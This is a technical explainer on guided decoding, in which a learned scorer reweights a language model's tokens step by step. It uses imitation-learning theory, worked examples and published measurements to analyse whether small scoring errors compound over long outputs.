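# Compounding error when a learned scorer steers generation step by step

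## How a learned scorer steers generation one step at a time

Guided decoding methods change the output of a generative model without retraining it. At each step a second model, often much smaller, rates the possible continuations, and these ratings make some continuations more likely and others less. Developers have used guided decoding to keep text on a topic, make translations more formal, reduce harmful answers and get more mathematics problems right. It takes less compute than fine-tuning a large model, and one small model can often steer several large ones. But the small model learns its ratings from data and gets some of them wrong. A long text needs hundreds or thousands of ratings in a row, so small errors could compound into large ones.

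### The steering rule

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the part of the text that already exists, the prefix, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer prefix. This is autoregressive generation, and it makes the probability of a whole output a product over its steps:

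P(output) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token H | all earlier tokens)

The horizon, H, is the number of steps. Some systems treat a block of tokens as one step, which doesn't change the mathematics. The base model is the frozen model that supplies these probabilities, and the scorer is the model that rates prefixes.

Suppose a developer wants outputs with some attribute, such as film reviews that are positive. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, obtained the rule for this from Bayes' theorem, applied to a single step:

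P(next | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(next | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + next)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after multiplying, the program rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The base model already supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given how it begins, and Yang and Klein trained a classifier to estimate it. Take the prefix "The film was", with three candidate words:

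| Next word | Base probability | Scorer's rating | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| long | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| dull | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The products sum to 0.53, and dividing each by 0.53 gives the last column. "Dull" still has a 6 per cent probability. When it is chosen, the next step starts from "The film was dull", and the scorer has to rate continuations of that.

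The rating concerns the finished text, so a word can be rated highly for what it makes likely later. One of Yang and Klein's steered samples on the topic of space mentions a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of space words that defined the topic, but it leads easily to "Earth", which was. To save computation, they rated only the base model's 200 most probable tokens at each step. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also rates only the top candidates. The rule worked well on the models of its day. When GPT-2 Medium was given the first lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets to complete, it never met the requirements of metre, rhyme and sentence ending without steering, but met them 44 per cent of the time with it.

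### The target distribution and the exact scorer

Bayes' theorem covers attributes that an output either has or lacks. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, state the problem for any final score that is zero or more. The target distribution is what perfect steering would sample from:

target(output) = base(output) × score(output) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. One way to sample from it is to generate whole outputs with the base model and accept each with a probability proportional to its score. This is exact and often hopeless. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely at every step, and a string scores 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. At 100 letters, about one string in 4 × 10¹⁷ passes.

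Steering step by step avoids that problem if the scorer is the value function. The value V of a prefix is the average final score of the outputs the base model produces when completing it. In the letter example, a prefix that already contains a c has value 0, and any other prefix has value (2/3)^n, where n is the number of letters still to come.

The proof that this scorer is exact takes a few lines. Add up the target probabilities of all outputs that begin with a given prefix. The sum is base(prefix) × V(prefix) / Z, because averaging the score over the completions is just what V does. Divide this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter, and the result is the target's own next-token probability:

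target(next | prefix) = base(next | prefix) × V(prefix + next) / V(prefix)

That is the steering rule with V as the rating. The divisor V(prefix) is the rescaling constant, so in the film example, if the ratings were exact, 0.53 would be the value of "The film was". Multiplying the step probabilities for a whole output cancels every intermediate value and leaves base(output) × score(output) / Z. Steering with the exact value function therefore samples from the target at any output length, without accumulating error. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) derives the same functions under the name "optimal twists".

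Outside toy problems, though, computing the value function is typically intractable, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out. Practical systems use an approximation.

### Where scorers come from

The approximation can be an attribute classifier, as in FUDGE. Yang and Klein gave every prefix of each training text the label of the whole text. For poetry and topic control, the texts were 10 million samples from the base model. For formal translation, they came from an existing dataset of formal and informal English that the base model did not generate.

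A reward model can also serve as the scorer. Reward models learn from pairs of answers which one people prefer, and many are available ready-made, but they are trained only on complete answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model trained this way can fit the preferences perfectly and still give any score to a partial answer. In their extreme case, every partial answer scores zero and the whole reward arrives with the last token, so generation is unguided until the final step. They proposed training on partial answers directly, treating the opening of a preferred answer as preferable to the opening of the rejected one.

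Regression on the base model's own completions estimates the value function more directly. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had the base model complete many answers, recorded the reward of each, and trained a scorer to predict that reward from every prefix. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average reward of the base model's completions from that prefix, which is the value function. Recent work on mathematical reasoning often has the same aim. For instance, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as the probability that it ends in a correct answer, and estimates this from a finite number of sampled continuations.

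When a reward is a number on some scale, the usual target weights each output by the exponential of its reward, so the exact scorer is the average of the exponentials. Controlled Decoding instead takes the exponential of the average reward. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how much this matters. One branch always yields a reward of 0.1, and the other yields 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. Suppose the base model picks each branch half the time and the exponent is ten times the reward. The exponential of the average then puts 62 per cent of the probability on the safe branch, while the exact scorer puts 0.2 per cent there. More training data cannot close that gap, because the regression has already found the correct average reward. Mudgal and colleagues proved Controlled Decoding's rule optimal, but for a trade-off set one token at a time, which they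 noted differs from the trade-off over whole outputs.

A scorer can also come from two small language models, one fine-tuned for the desired behaviour and one not. It rates each token by dividing the tuned model's probability for that token by the untuned model's. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) applies this ratio by adding the difference between the two models' raw output scores to a large model's scores. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of scorer implicit, and calls a scorer trained to output a value explicit.

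### Distance and guidance strength

Papers on this topic often use two measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the film example, the largest difference is on "good", which has probability 0.75 in the steered distribution and 0.50 in the base distribution, so the distance is about 0.25. KL divergence is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. In the film example it is about 0.21. Total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

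Most methods multiply the logarithm of the rating by an adjustable number called the guidance strength. At strength 0, the base model runs unchanged. At strength 2, the program squares each rating, and the film probabilities become 0.86 for "good", 0.13 for "long" and 0.01 for "dull". When the scorer outputs a reward, the program multiplies the base probability by exp(strength × reward). *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) derives this form as the one that raises the expected rating of the next token to a chosen level with the least change from the base model, measured by KL divergence.

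Changing the steering strength from 1 introduces error even when the scorer is exact. If an output's score can only be 0 or 1, squaring it leaves the target unchanged, but the steered model still moves away from that target. Yang and Klein observed that any strength other than 1 departs from their Bayesian derivation, and they kept it at 1 in the poetry task.

Steering with a learned scorer can move a model far from its base distribution for little gain. Mudgal and colleagues compared methods only at KL divergences below 10 from the base model, because they expected significant overfitting to the reward beyond that. Zhou and colleagues later steered Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on competition mathematics. The exponential-of-the-average scorer raised accuracy from 43.9 to 45.3 per cent at a KL divergence of 26.8, while their own scorer, built on the exact form, reached 46.7 per cent at 8.7.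 On school arithmetic, steering strongly enough with the first scorer gave worse results than no steering. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) retested Controlled Decoding on Llama 3 8B at a range of strengths and found no useful setting. Performance fell under one reward model and barely rose under another, and doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 prompt–response pairs of the same kind did not help. These results do not show what went wrong inside the scorer.

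### Accumulated bias and unfamiliar prefixes

KL divergence has a property that makes it the natural tool for studying errors over many steps. Over a whole output it equals a sum of per-step divergences:

KL(steered, target) = sum over steps 1 to H of the average KL between the two next-token distributions

with each average taken over prefixes that the steered model generates. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the identity to measure how far steering moves a model from its base, and Rohatgi and colleagues use it for the distance to the target. Error can grow through the number of terms in this sum, or through the prefixes over which the averages run.

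Bias accumulation is error growth that comes from the number of terms. If the scorer in the earlier example of strings of a, b and c is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by 10 per cent, the steered model writes a with probability 0.524 at each step, where the target has 0.5. The total variation distance from the target is 0.02 after one step, about 0.19 after 100 and about 0.55 after 1,000, even though the scorer is never off by more than 10 per cent. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the distance in this example grows at least in proportion to the overrating times the square root of the number of steps, until it levels off. Training the scorer on steered text would not in itself help, because the scorer is no worse there than elsewhere. A remedy has to shrink the error at each step or make the errors cancel between steps.

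Covariate shift is a different failure, in which the scorer is accurate on the prefixes in its training data but inaccurate on those it scores in use. Steering produces such unfamiliar prefixes by design. In the film example, the steered model picks "good" about one and a half times as often as the base model does. If a run of 20 steps favours its tokens by the same factor, the resulting prefix is nearly 3,800 times as common in steered text as in base text, and the training data of a scorer fitted on base text may contain nothing like it. The prefix's true value is the same whichever model wrote it, but the training data provide little evidence of that value. Zhou and colleagues raised this objection to scorers trained only on the base model's output, because accuracy on that output does not guarantee accuracy on steered text. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026)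 traces the same worry about generated text back to behaviour cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions and then ends up in situations missing from the recordings. The obvious remedy here is to have the steered model write the first part of a text, have the base model finish it, and train the scorer on the result.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports on language-model agents in a simulated web shop, steered by a probe that reads a value from the model's internal state and ranks pairs of options correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Steering improved the agents' reward, but the paper suggests that the probe's mistakes, repeated over long tasks, may have cancelled part of the gain. An accuracy of 80 per cent on every prefix would be enough to cause this, but so would a higher accuracy on familiar prefixes and a much lower one on prefixes that steering produced.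 Telling these two failures apart requires measuring the probe's accuracy separately on prefixes it helped to choose.

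## The case that steering errors compound

The argument that small errors compound over many steps comes largely from research on imitation learning. Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) describes a model that learned to steer a car in a video game by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The model predicted the human driver's steering accurately, even on recordings outside its training data, but it still failed three or four times a lap, and training on more recordings did not fix this. The human had kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained few images from near the edge. A small steering error brought the car closer to the edge, where the model was more likely to make another error.

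### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has H steps (imitation papers usually write T), and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Then:

cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + H²ε

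The reasoning is short. Start the learner and the expert together and follow them until they first disagree. Up to that point they have been in the same situations, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most ε_t, the learner's error rate at step t in the expert's situations. After it, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε tells us nothing about its behaviour there. The proof therefore assumes the maximum cost of 1 for that step and every later one, which makes H − t + 1 steps:

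extra cost ≤ sum over t of ε_t × (H − t + 1) ≤ H × (sum of ε_t) = H × Hε

One factor of H is the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other is the number of steps that mistake can affect. If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle expression equals εH(H + 1)/2, about half the bound.

The quadratic bound cannot be improved in general, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite two examples that show why. One is a task from the 2010 paper where the learner's cost is (1 − Hε) times the expert's cost, plus H²ε. A learner has this cost if, with probability Hε, it goes wrong at the first step and incurs the full cost at all H steps, and otherwise matches the expert. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, it fails completely in one run out of ten. If the expert's cost is zero,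 the learner's average cost is 10, compared with 0.1 if its mistakes were isolated. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a task with only three states is enough to reach the bound.

The other example is from Kääriäinen (2006) and is closer to text generation. A model learns to predict the next symbol of a sequence from the correct previous symbol, and it errs with probability ε. In use it has to work from its own previous prediction instead. The expected number of wrong symbols can then be:

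H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

A sequence with two possible symbols, in which each correct symbol determines the next, gives exactly this number. One slip puts the model on the wrong symbol, and it stays wrong until another slip happens to put it right. The symbol at step t is therefore wrong whenever the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and adding this up over the steps gives the formula. For an error rate of 1 per cent:

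| Steps | Mistakes if errors stay independent (Hε) | Mistakes by Kääriäinen's formula | Bound (H²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

At 100 steps, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time in training gets about 29 symbols wrong. The growth is nearly quadratic at first and then flattens, because the share of wrong symbols never rises above a half. (The bound itself is of no use at 1,000 steps, since a sequence cannot contain more mistakes than symbols.)

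Unlike the car, the two-symbol model never becomes less accurate. It derives the next symbol from a wrong symbol as reliably as from a right one, but after a mistake it is continuing the wrong sequence. Error can therefore grow nearly quadratically without unfamiliar situations, as long as later steps carry a mistake forward.

Collecting more demonstrations reduces ε but does not change how the error depends on length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved upper and lower bounds on the gap between the expert and a learner that has only demonstrations. For a fixed number of demonstrations, both bounds grow as H². Foster and colleagues found that this quadratic dependence is unavoidable in general when the expert acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, but they also identified conditions that remove it.

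### Steering as imitation

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, describe how ordinary text generation fits this framework. The language model is the learner, the text so far (the prefix) is the situation, and the next token is the action. Appending the token produces the next situation. For steering, the situations are still prefixes. The expert is the perfectly steered model, whose next-token probabilities come from the exact value function, and the learner is the steered model a developer actually has, with its imperfect scorer.

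Both models draw tokens at random, so "mistake" needs a new definition. We can use the total variation distance between their next-token distributions, because we can draw a token from each so that the two tokens differ with exactly that probability. Let ε be the average distance per step, on prefixes from the target distribution. The same proof then shows that the two models' whole outputs differ with probability at most Hε, and that the summed cost of the steps rises by at most H²ε. *PSG* uses the same two rates for models that build a ranked list one item at a time.

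*PSG* (2026) calculates that choosing the items in pairs halves the number of steps and cuts the loss of reward to nearly a quarter, provided the error per step does not rise.

Steering is worse off than behaviour cloning in one respect. A cloned driver trains on the expert's own situations, so training at least controls ε. A scorer often trains on prefixes from the base model, and the perfectly steered model may write very different ones. In the earlier example of strings of a, b and c, where a single c means failure, a given string of 100 letters without a c is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as common in the target distribution as in the base model's output. A scorer could therefore be wrong on every string in the target distribution and still be accurate on almost everything the base model writes. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee good samples given only a limit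 on the scorer's average relative error over base text. A limit on its absolute error is not enough either. With 50 letters still to come, the true value of a good prefix is about 1.6 billionths, so an error of one millionth would be more than 600 times as large as the value itself.

The comparison is loose in other respects, and most of the differences favour steering. The scorer only reweights a base model that is already competent, and that model continues "The film was dull" as fluently as "The film was good". The assumption that everything after the first mistake is worthless is therefore far too pessimistic, though how pessimistic depends on the score. A review with one gloomy sentence can still turn out positive, but a string that must not contain the letter c cannot recover once a c appears. Bagnell recommends reading the horizon in the bound as the number of steps over which one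 mistake can propagate, which may be much smaller than the length of the text.

In some tasks, an early mistake cannot be undone. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model to write matching brackets and steered it with a trained scorer. They took one prompt on which steering succeeded about half the time and recorded the first token after which no continuation could be correct. It was most often the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens, so the model frequently spent more than half of its steps completing a string that could no longer be correct.

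The training labels also differ. A cloned driver learns actions, so its error rate counts wrong actions. A scorer learns scores, and an error in a score matters only if it changes the comparison between candidate tokens. A scorer that overrates every continuation by 10 per cent still steers perfectly, because rescaling the probabilities removes the common factor. But a scorer can estimate the value of every prefix almost correctly and still compare candidates wrongly if their values differ by less than its error. Developers therefore cannot determine ε from the scorer's training loss.

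### Small scoring errors that add up

Rohatgi and colleagues avoid these difficulties by analysing steering itself. In the letter example, the scorer that overrates prefixes ending in a gives that letter a probability of 0.524 at each step instead of 0.5. The steps are independent, so the only difference between steered strings and target strings is in how many a's they tend to contain:

| Letters | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, steered | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
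|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,310 | 25 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's is too small to distinguish from random variation at 100 letters, but at 10,000 letters it is nearly five standard deviations, so counting the a's almost always shows which model wrote the string.

All of these steered strings would still pass, because the scorer correctly rates any prefix with a c at zero, so the steered model never writes a c. But it produces the passing strings in the wrong proportions. About half of the target's probability belongs to strings in which no more than half the letters are a's, and at 10,000 letters the steered model writes each of those at least 80,000 times less often than it should. This wouldn't matter to a developer who wanted any passing string, but it would badly skew the results for one who wanted a fair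 sample, for example to test a program on varied inputs.

In their other example, the error does reduce the reward. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. They set the guidance strength so that a perfectly steered model writes 1 with probability 0.73. The scorer is accurate but one step late, giving each prefix the true value of the prefix without its last token. When the program compares "…0" with "…1", both get the same rating, which cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled, so the base model's probabilities don't change. The steered model therefore averages 50 ones in 100 tokens, while a perfectly steered model would average 73.

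This late scorer's ratings contain no information about the one choice the steered model has to make, even though they look good by most measures. They are never off by more than a factor of 1.9, and on random 50-token prefixes the logarithm of the rating has a correlation of 0.99 with the logarithm of the true value. The ratings would separate promising texts from unpromising ones very well.

Real training can produce something similar. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this with strings of 0s and 1s in blocks of four or five digits. The base model chooses the digits at random, except that the last digit of a block is 0 if the earlier digits contain an even number of 1s, and 1 otherwise. A string passes if every block ends in 0. Once the second-to-last digit is chosen, the last digit is determined, but a scorer can predict it only by computing whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which is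 notoriously hard for neural networks to learn. When the block is complete, the scorer only needs to check whether the last digit is 0. The trained scorers learned to score complete blocks accurately much sooner than blocks missing their last digit. A scorer that has learned only to score complete blocks gives no guidance on the second-to-last digit, so each block fails half the time. A string of eight blocks then passes once in 256 attempts on average, and a string of ten blocks once in 1,024.

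These are all cases of bias accumulation, and none of them needs covariate shift. The late scorer is late everywhere, and the scorer that favours *a* is equally wrong everywhere. In the experiment with blocks, the researchers measured the scorers' mistakes on prefixes from the target distribution, so unfamiliar prefixes cannot explain them. The overrating of *a* adds up because the scorer's ratings do not fit together from one step to the next, whereas some scorers are constructed so that their ratings do.

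### Rates of growth

Claims that error grows "linearly" or "quadratically" often refer to different quantities. KL divergence from the target grows linearly when each step contributes a similar amount. Rohatgi and colleagues derive an upper bound for any scorer whose ratings are always within a factor κ of the true value. At each step, the steered probability of a token is at most κ² times its target probability, with one factor of κ from the token's rating and one from the rescaling. The KL divergence is therefore at most 2 log κ per step and 2H log κ over an output of H steps.

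The limit can be very loose. For ratings within 10 per cent, it allows a KL divergence of 0.19 per step, but the scorer that favours *a* adds only 0.0011, because the divergence from a small, even bias grows roughly with the square of the bias. Even so, 0.0011 per step adds up to 11 over 10,000 steps, and the late scorer reaches that total in fewer than 100 steps.

In the letter example, the surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in the number of a's grows as √H. Total variation distance depends on the ratio of the two, so it grows only as √H.

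Quadratic growth requires a loss that adds up over the steps, such as the number of wrong lines in a long calculation, and mistakes that harm every later step. If only a single final score between 0 and 1 counts, the expected loss is at most the total variation distance, which is at most Hε. Foster and colleagues write the general bound as R × H × ε, where R is the largest possible total reward. With a reward of up to 1 at every step, R equals H and the bound is quadratic in H. With only a final score, R is 1 and the bound is linear.

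| Measure | Growth with the number of steps | Change from 100 to 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Summed cost of all steps, worst case | H² | up to 16 times |
| KL divergence, same error at every step | H | 4 times |
| Total variation distance, letter example | √H, then levels off | about 2 times (0.19 to 0.37) |

A linear bound on the loss in final score guarantees little when ε is large. With the late scorers in the block experiment, the probability of a passing string halves with every block.

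### Measurements on language models

Early tests of whether errors compound in practice used language models without a scorer. In training, a language model predicts each token of a human text from the tokens before it, but in use it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and they disagreed about whether it did harm. Arora and colleagues list three papers from 2019: two, by Xu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, that confirmed the effect, and one, by He and colleagues, that found language models could recover from their own errors.

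Arora and colleagues measured the growth of error directly. They had the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens, up to a length of 512 tokens. Their expert was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. They compared the two models' next-token distributions by KL divergence, both on real Wikipedia text and on text that GPT-2 had written. If GPT-2 were no worse on its own text, its total error would be its error per token on Wikipedia text times the number of tokens. The total grew faster than that, and they described the growth as near-quadratic.

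The excess over this baseline depended on the method of choosing tokens. It was 61 per cent when GPT-2 always took the most probable token and 70 per cent with beam search, which tracks several of the most probable continuations at once. It was 39 per cent with ordinary sampling and 25 per cent with sampling from a flattened distribution. The model and its error on Wikipedia text were the same throughout, so the differences came from the prefixes each method produced. This may bear on steering, since a high guidance strength also concentrates probability on a few tokens.

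They also found that perplexity, a standard test of how well a model predicts human text, did not reveal the problem. Its correlation with the error per step on human text was 0.9997, but its correlation with the average error on GPT-2's own text was only 0.40. A scorer's accuracy on held-out training prefixes could be just as poor a guide to its performance during steering.

The error curve has a near-quadratic shape, but the errors are far smaller than the quadratic bound allows. Over several hundred tokens, the bound would allow a total error hundreds of times the baseline, while the measured totals were between 1.25 and 1.7 times the baseline. The expert, a small model fine-tuned on well-edited articles, is itself unreliable on repetitive, incoherent text, so part of the measured excess may be disagreement between two models that are both unreliable on such text.

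*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tries to isolate how errors carry forward in language models that predict how a described world will change over many steps. One version feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, and another does not. With the same underlying model, data and training recipe, the version that reused its predictions was less accurate over long horizons, and the gap remained as training improved. When the researchers inserted a made-up fact into the state, that version kept carrying it forward, while in the other version its effect faded. This test gives better evidence of compounding than a rise in errors towards the end of a text, which could also occur because the later parts are harder. *Knossos and Ariadne* (2026), which cites findings of more errors late in the responses of vision-language models, builds such a rise into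 its analysis without assuming that position causes the errors.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) comes closer to steering. It applies guidance at each step by pushing a model's predictions away from those of a weaker reference, though it uses no learned scorer. On multiple-choice questions, where the model only scores the given answers, guidance improved accuracy over a wide range of strengths, with the best results near 0.5. When the model had to write its answers, the useful range was only 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy fell steeply at higher strengths. The paper explains this drop as early token changes compounding across the text that follows. Applying the full strength only where the two most likely tokens were close in probability preserved some improvement at maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1. The comparison is consistent with compounding but doesn't rule out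 other explanations, because the written tasks differed from the multiple-choice ones in more than length.

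## The case that compounding can be avoided

Foster and colleagues measure the share of whole runs in which the learner disagrees with its expert at least once, rather than the share of steps used in the quadratic bound. The remaining runs match the expert's, so if a run's total reward lies between 0 and R, the learner loses at most R times this share, a bound that doesn't include the number of steps.

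### Counting runs instead of steps

Counting whole runs removes covariate shift from the calculation. The expert and the learner follow the same path until they first disagree, so the share of runs with a disagreement is the same for the expert's runs as for the learner's. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate this share. The learner's behaviour after a disagreement doesn't affect the bound, because the bound already treats the whole run as lost.

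The limit that the recordings place on this share also does not depend on the length of a run. Suppose an expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and a learner has a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. The learner picks one that agrees with the expert at every step of 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in more than 1.7 per cent of runs would match all 1,000 recordings with a probability of less than one in 20 million. The chance that any of the million candidates is such a policy and still matches every recording is therefore below 5 per cent. So with 95 per cent confidence, the learner loses at most 1.7 per cent of the maximum reward, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

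The older calculation gives nothing useful in this case. It multiplies an error rate of 1.7 per cent per step by 100 steps, for a possible loss of 170 per cent. This combines two worst cases that cannot both occur, because the error rate per step is that high only if a bad run is wrong at every step, and multiplying by the number of steps makes sense only if each bad run contains a single mistake.

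Perfect agreement with the recordings is a fragile condition, however. If training leaves even a small error per step, the possible loss grows with the number of steps again. The main result of Foster and colleagues therefore concerns behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models. It charges the learner the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over a run, these logarithms give the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so the loss compares whole runs even though a program computes it step by step. The guarantee is:

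loss of reward ≤ 4R × D² ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over runs. It is the sum, over all possible runs, of the squared difference between the square roots of the run's two probabilities. If training stops short of the best candidate, the extra loss depends on how far short it stops, but not on the number of steps.

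The guarantee requires realizability, which means that the expert is among the candidates. The horizon can still enter through R, if every step carries a reward, or through the number of candidates, if the learner has separate parameters for each step. For an expert that does not act at random, Foster and colleagues find that the loss grows as follows:

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
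|---|---|---|
| Only a final score | no growth | H |
| A reward at every step | H | H² |

With separate parameters for each step, every added step multiplies the number of candidates, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of steps, H. The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues belongs in the bottom right cell. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a transformer that generates text and receives one final score belongs in the top left cell.

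A steered model draws its tokens at random, though, and two copies of the same random expert would often disagree. For random experts, Foster and colleagues compare only the distributions over runs, and their guarantee is weaker because halving the loss takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. The loss still doesn't grow with the horizon if the only reward is a final score. With a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed grows as H², or as H if no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

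Foster and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks, at horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking to the right, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player earns reward for destroying enemies. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not earn more. As the horizon grew, the learner's loss hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. They think the fall may be because longer runs contain more examples.

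These two tests met the theorem's conditions by design. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, the expert did not act at random, and a longer run was no harder than a short one. The tests also do not show that the logarithmic loss was responsible, since squared error did about as well in Walker2d.

In the test closest to text, a small transformer learned from another transformer's examples to complete strings with three kinds of brackets, earning 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of examples fixed, its loss did increase with the length of the string. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer strings need a more complex expert and the learner then has to search a larger set of candidates. As evidence, they report that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity, the product of the norms of its weight matrices, grew with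 string length. This measure grew much less in a simple driving game, where the loss rose only slightly. That fits the theory, but it also means that error can grow with length even under a bound without H in its formula, whenever longer texts are harder to write.

### Scorers whose ratings fit together

The guarantee for behaviour cloning depends on how the learner's training works. Rohatgi and colleagues identify a property of the scorer itself that prevents compounding, whatever its training. A scorer is consistent if its rating of each prefix equals the base model's average of its ratings one token later. Writing V̂ for the scorer's rating, to distinguish it from the true value V:

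V̂(prefix) = sum over next tokens of base(next | prefix) × V̂(prefix + next)

The right-hand side is also the constant that the program divides by when it rescales the steered probabilities to sum to 1. For a consistent scorer, therefore:

steered(next | prefix) = base(next | prefix) × V̂(prefix + next) / V̂(prefix)

When these probabilities are multiplied over a whole output, each intermediate rating appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels:

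steered(output) = base(output) × V̂(output) / V̂(empty prefix)

The same cancellation makes steering with the true value function exact, and it also occurs when the ratings are wrong. The steered model still samples exactly from the base distribution reweighted by the scorer's last rating. If every rating is within a factor κ of the true value, the first and last ratings can each contribute an error factor of at most κ, so no output's probability is off by more than a factor of κ². If the ratings are within 10 per cent, for example, each output's probability is within 21 per cent, regardless of the output's length.

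Without consistency, the rescaling constant differs from the previous rating, so the two don't cancel. Each step can then multiply the error by up to κ², giving a limit of κ^(2H) over the whole output. If ratings are accurate to within 10 per cent, that limit is about 190 million for 100 steps. The scorer from the letter example, which overrates prefixes ending in *a* by 10 per cent, stays far below the limit but still makes a string of 100 a's about 105 times too common.

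A small change would make that scorer consistent. It keeps the ratings of complete strings and replaces each earlier rating with the base model's average of the ratings that follow it. The original scorer rates a prefix without a c at 1.1 times its true value if it ends in *a* and at exactly its true value if it ends in *b*. In both cases the average of the next ratings is 1.05 times the prefix's true value, because one of the two useful continuations has a rating 10 per cent too high. After the change, every incomplete string without a c is rated at 1.05 times its true value, so this common factor cancels and only the choice of the last letter remains biased. The total variation distance from the target is then 0.02 at any length, whereas the original scorer reaches 0.98 at 10,000 letters.

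Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. If a scorer is within a factor κ of the true value, the total variation distance after H steps is at most H√(2 log κ), or √(2 log κ) if the scorer is also consistent. With a large vocabulary, approximate sampling adds a small term to both bounds. When ratings are within 10 per cent of the true value, the bound for a consistent scorer is 0.44 at any length, while the general bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, at the third step.

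The factor of H in the general limit is larger than necessary. The limit of 2H log κ on the KL divergence implies a total variation distance of at most √(H log κ). This limit grows as √H, like the distance in the letter example, though it too passes 1 after 11 steps.

A scorer can be consistent without being accurate. One that rates every prefix 1 is perfectly consistent but leaves the base model unchanged. The factor κ must also cover the scorer's errors on complete outputs, so if those errors grow with length, κ grows too and the bound again depends on the horizon. This can happen with scorers that divide a tuned model's probability by the base model's. They are consistent by construction, but they rate a complete output by multiplying H ratios.

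Regression does not guarantee consistency, because its loss does not penalize a mismatch between a prefix's rating and the ratings of its continuations. The mismatch disappears if the regression finds the true value function. In practice, limited data, limited capacity and incomplete training leave errors of different sizes at different prefixes.

The experiment with blocks of digits shows how this happens. A scorer that cannot predict the last digit of a block minimizes its squared error by giving the unfinished block half the rating of a good one. But the earlier digits determine the last digit, so the average of the next ratings is either the full rating or zero. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a separate network for each prefix length, which makes such mismatches more likely, but a single network can also learn some positions sooner than others.

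### Recovery after a mistake

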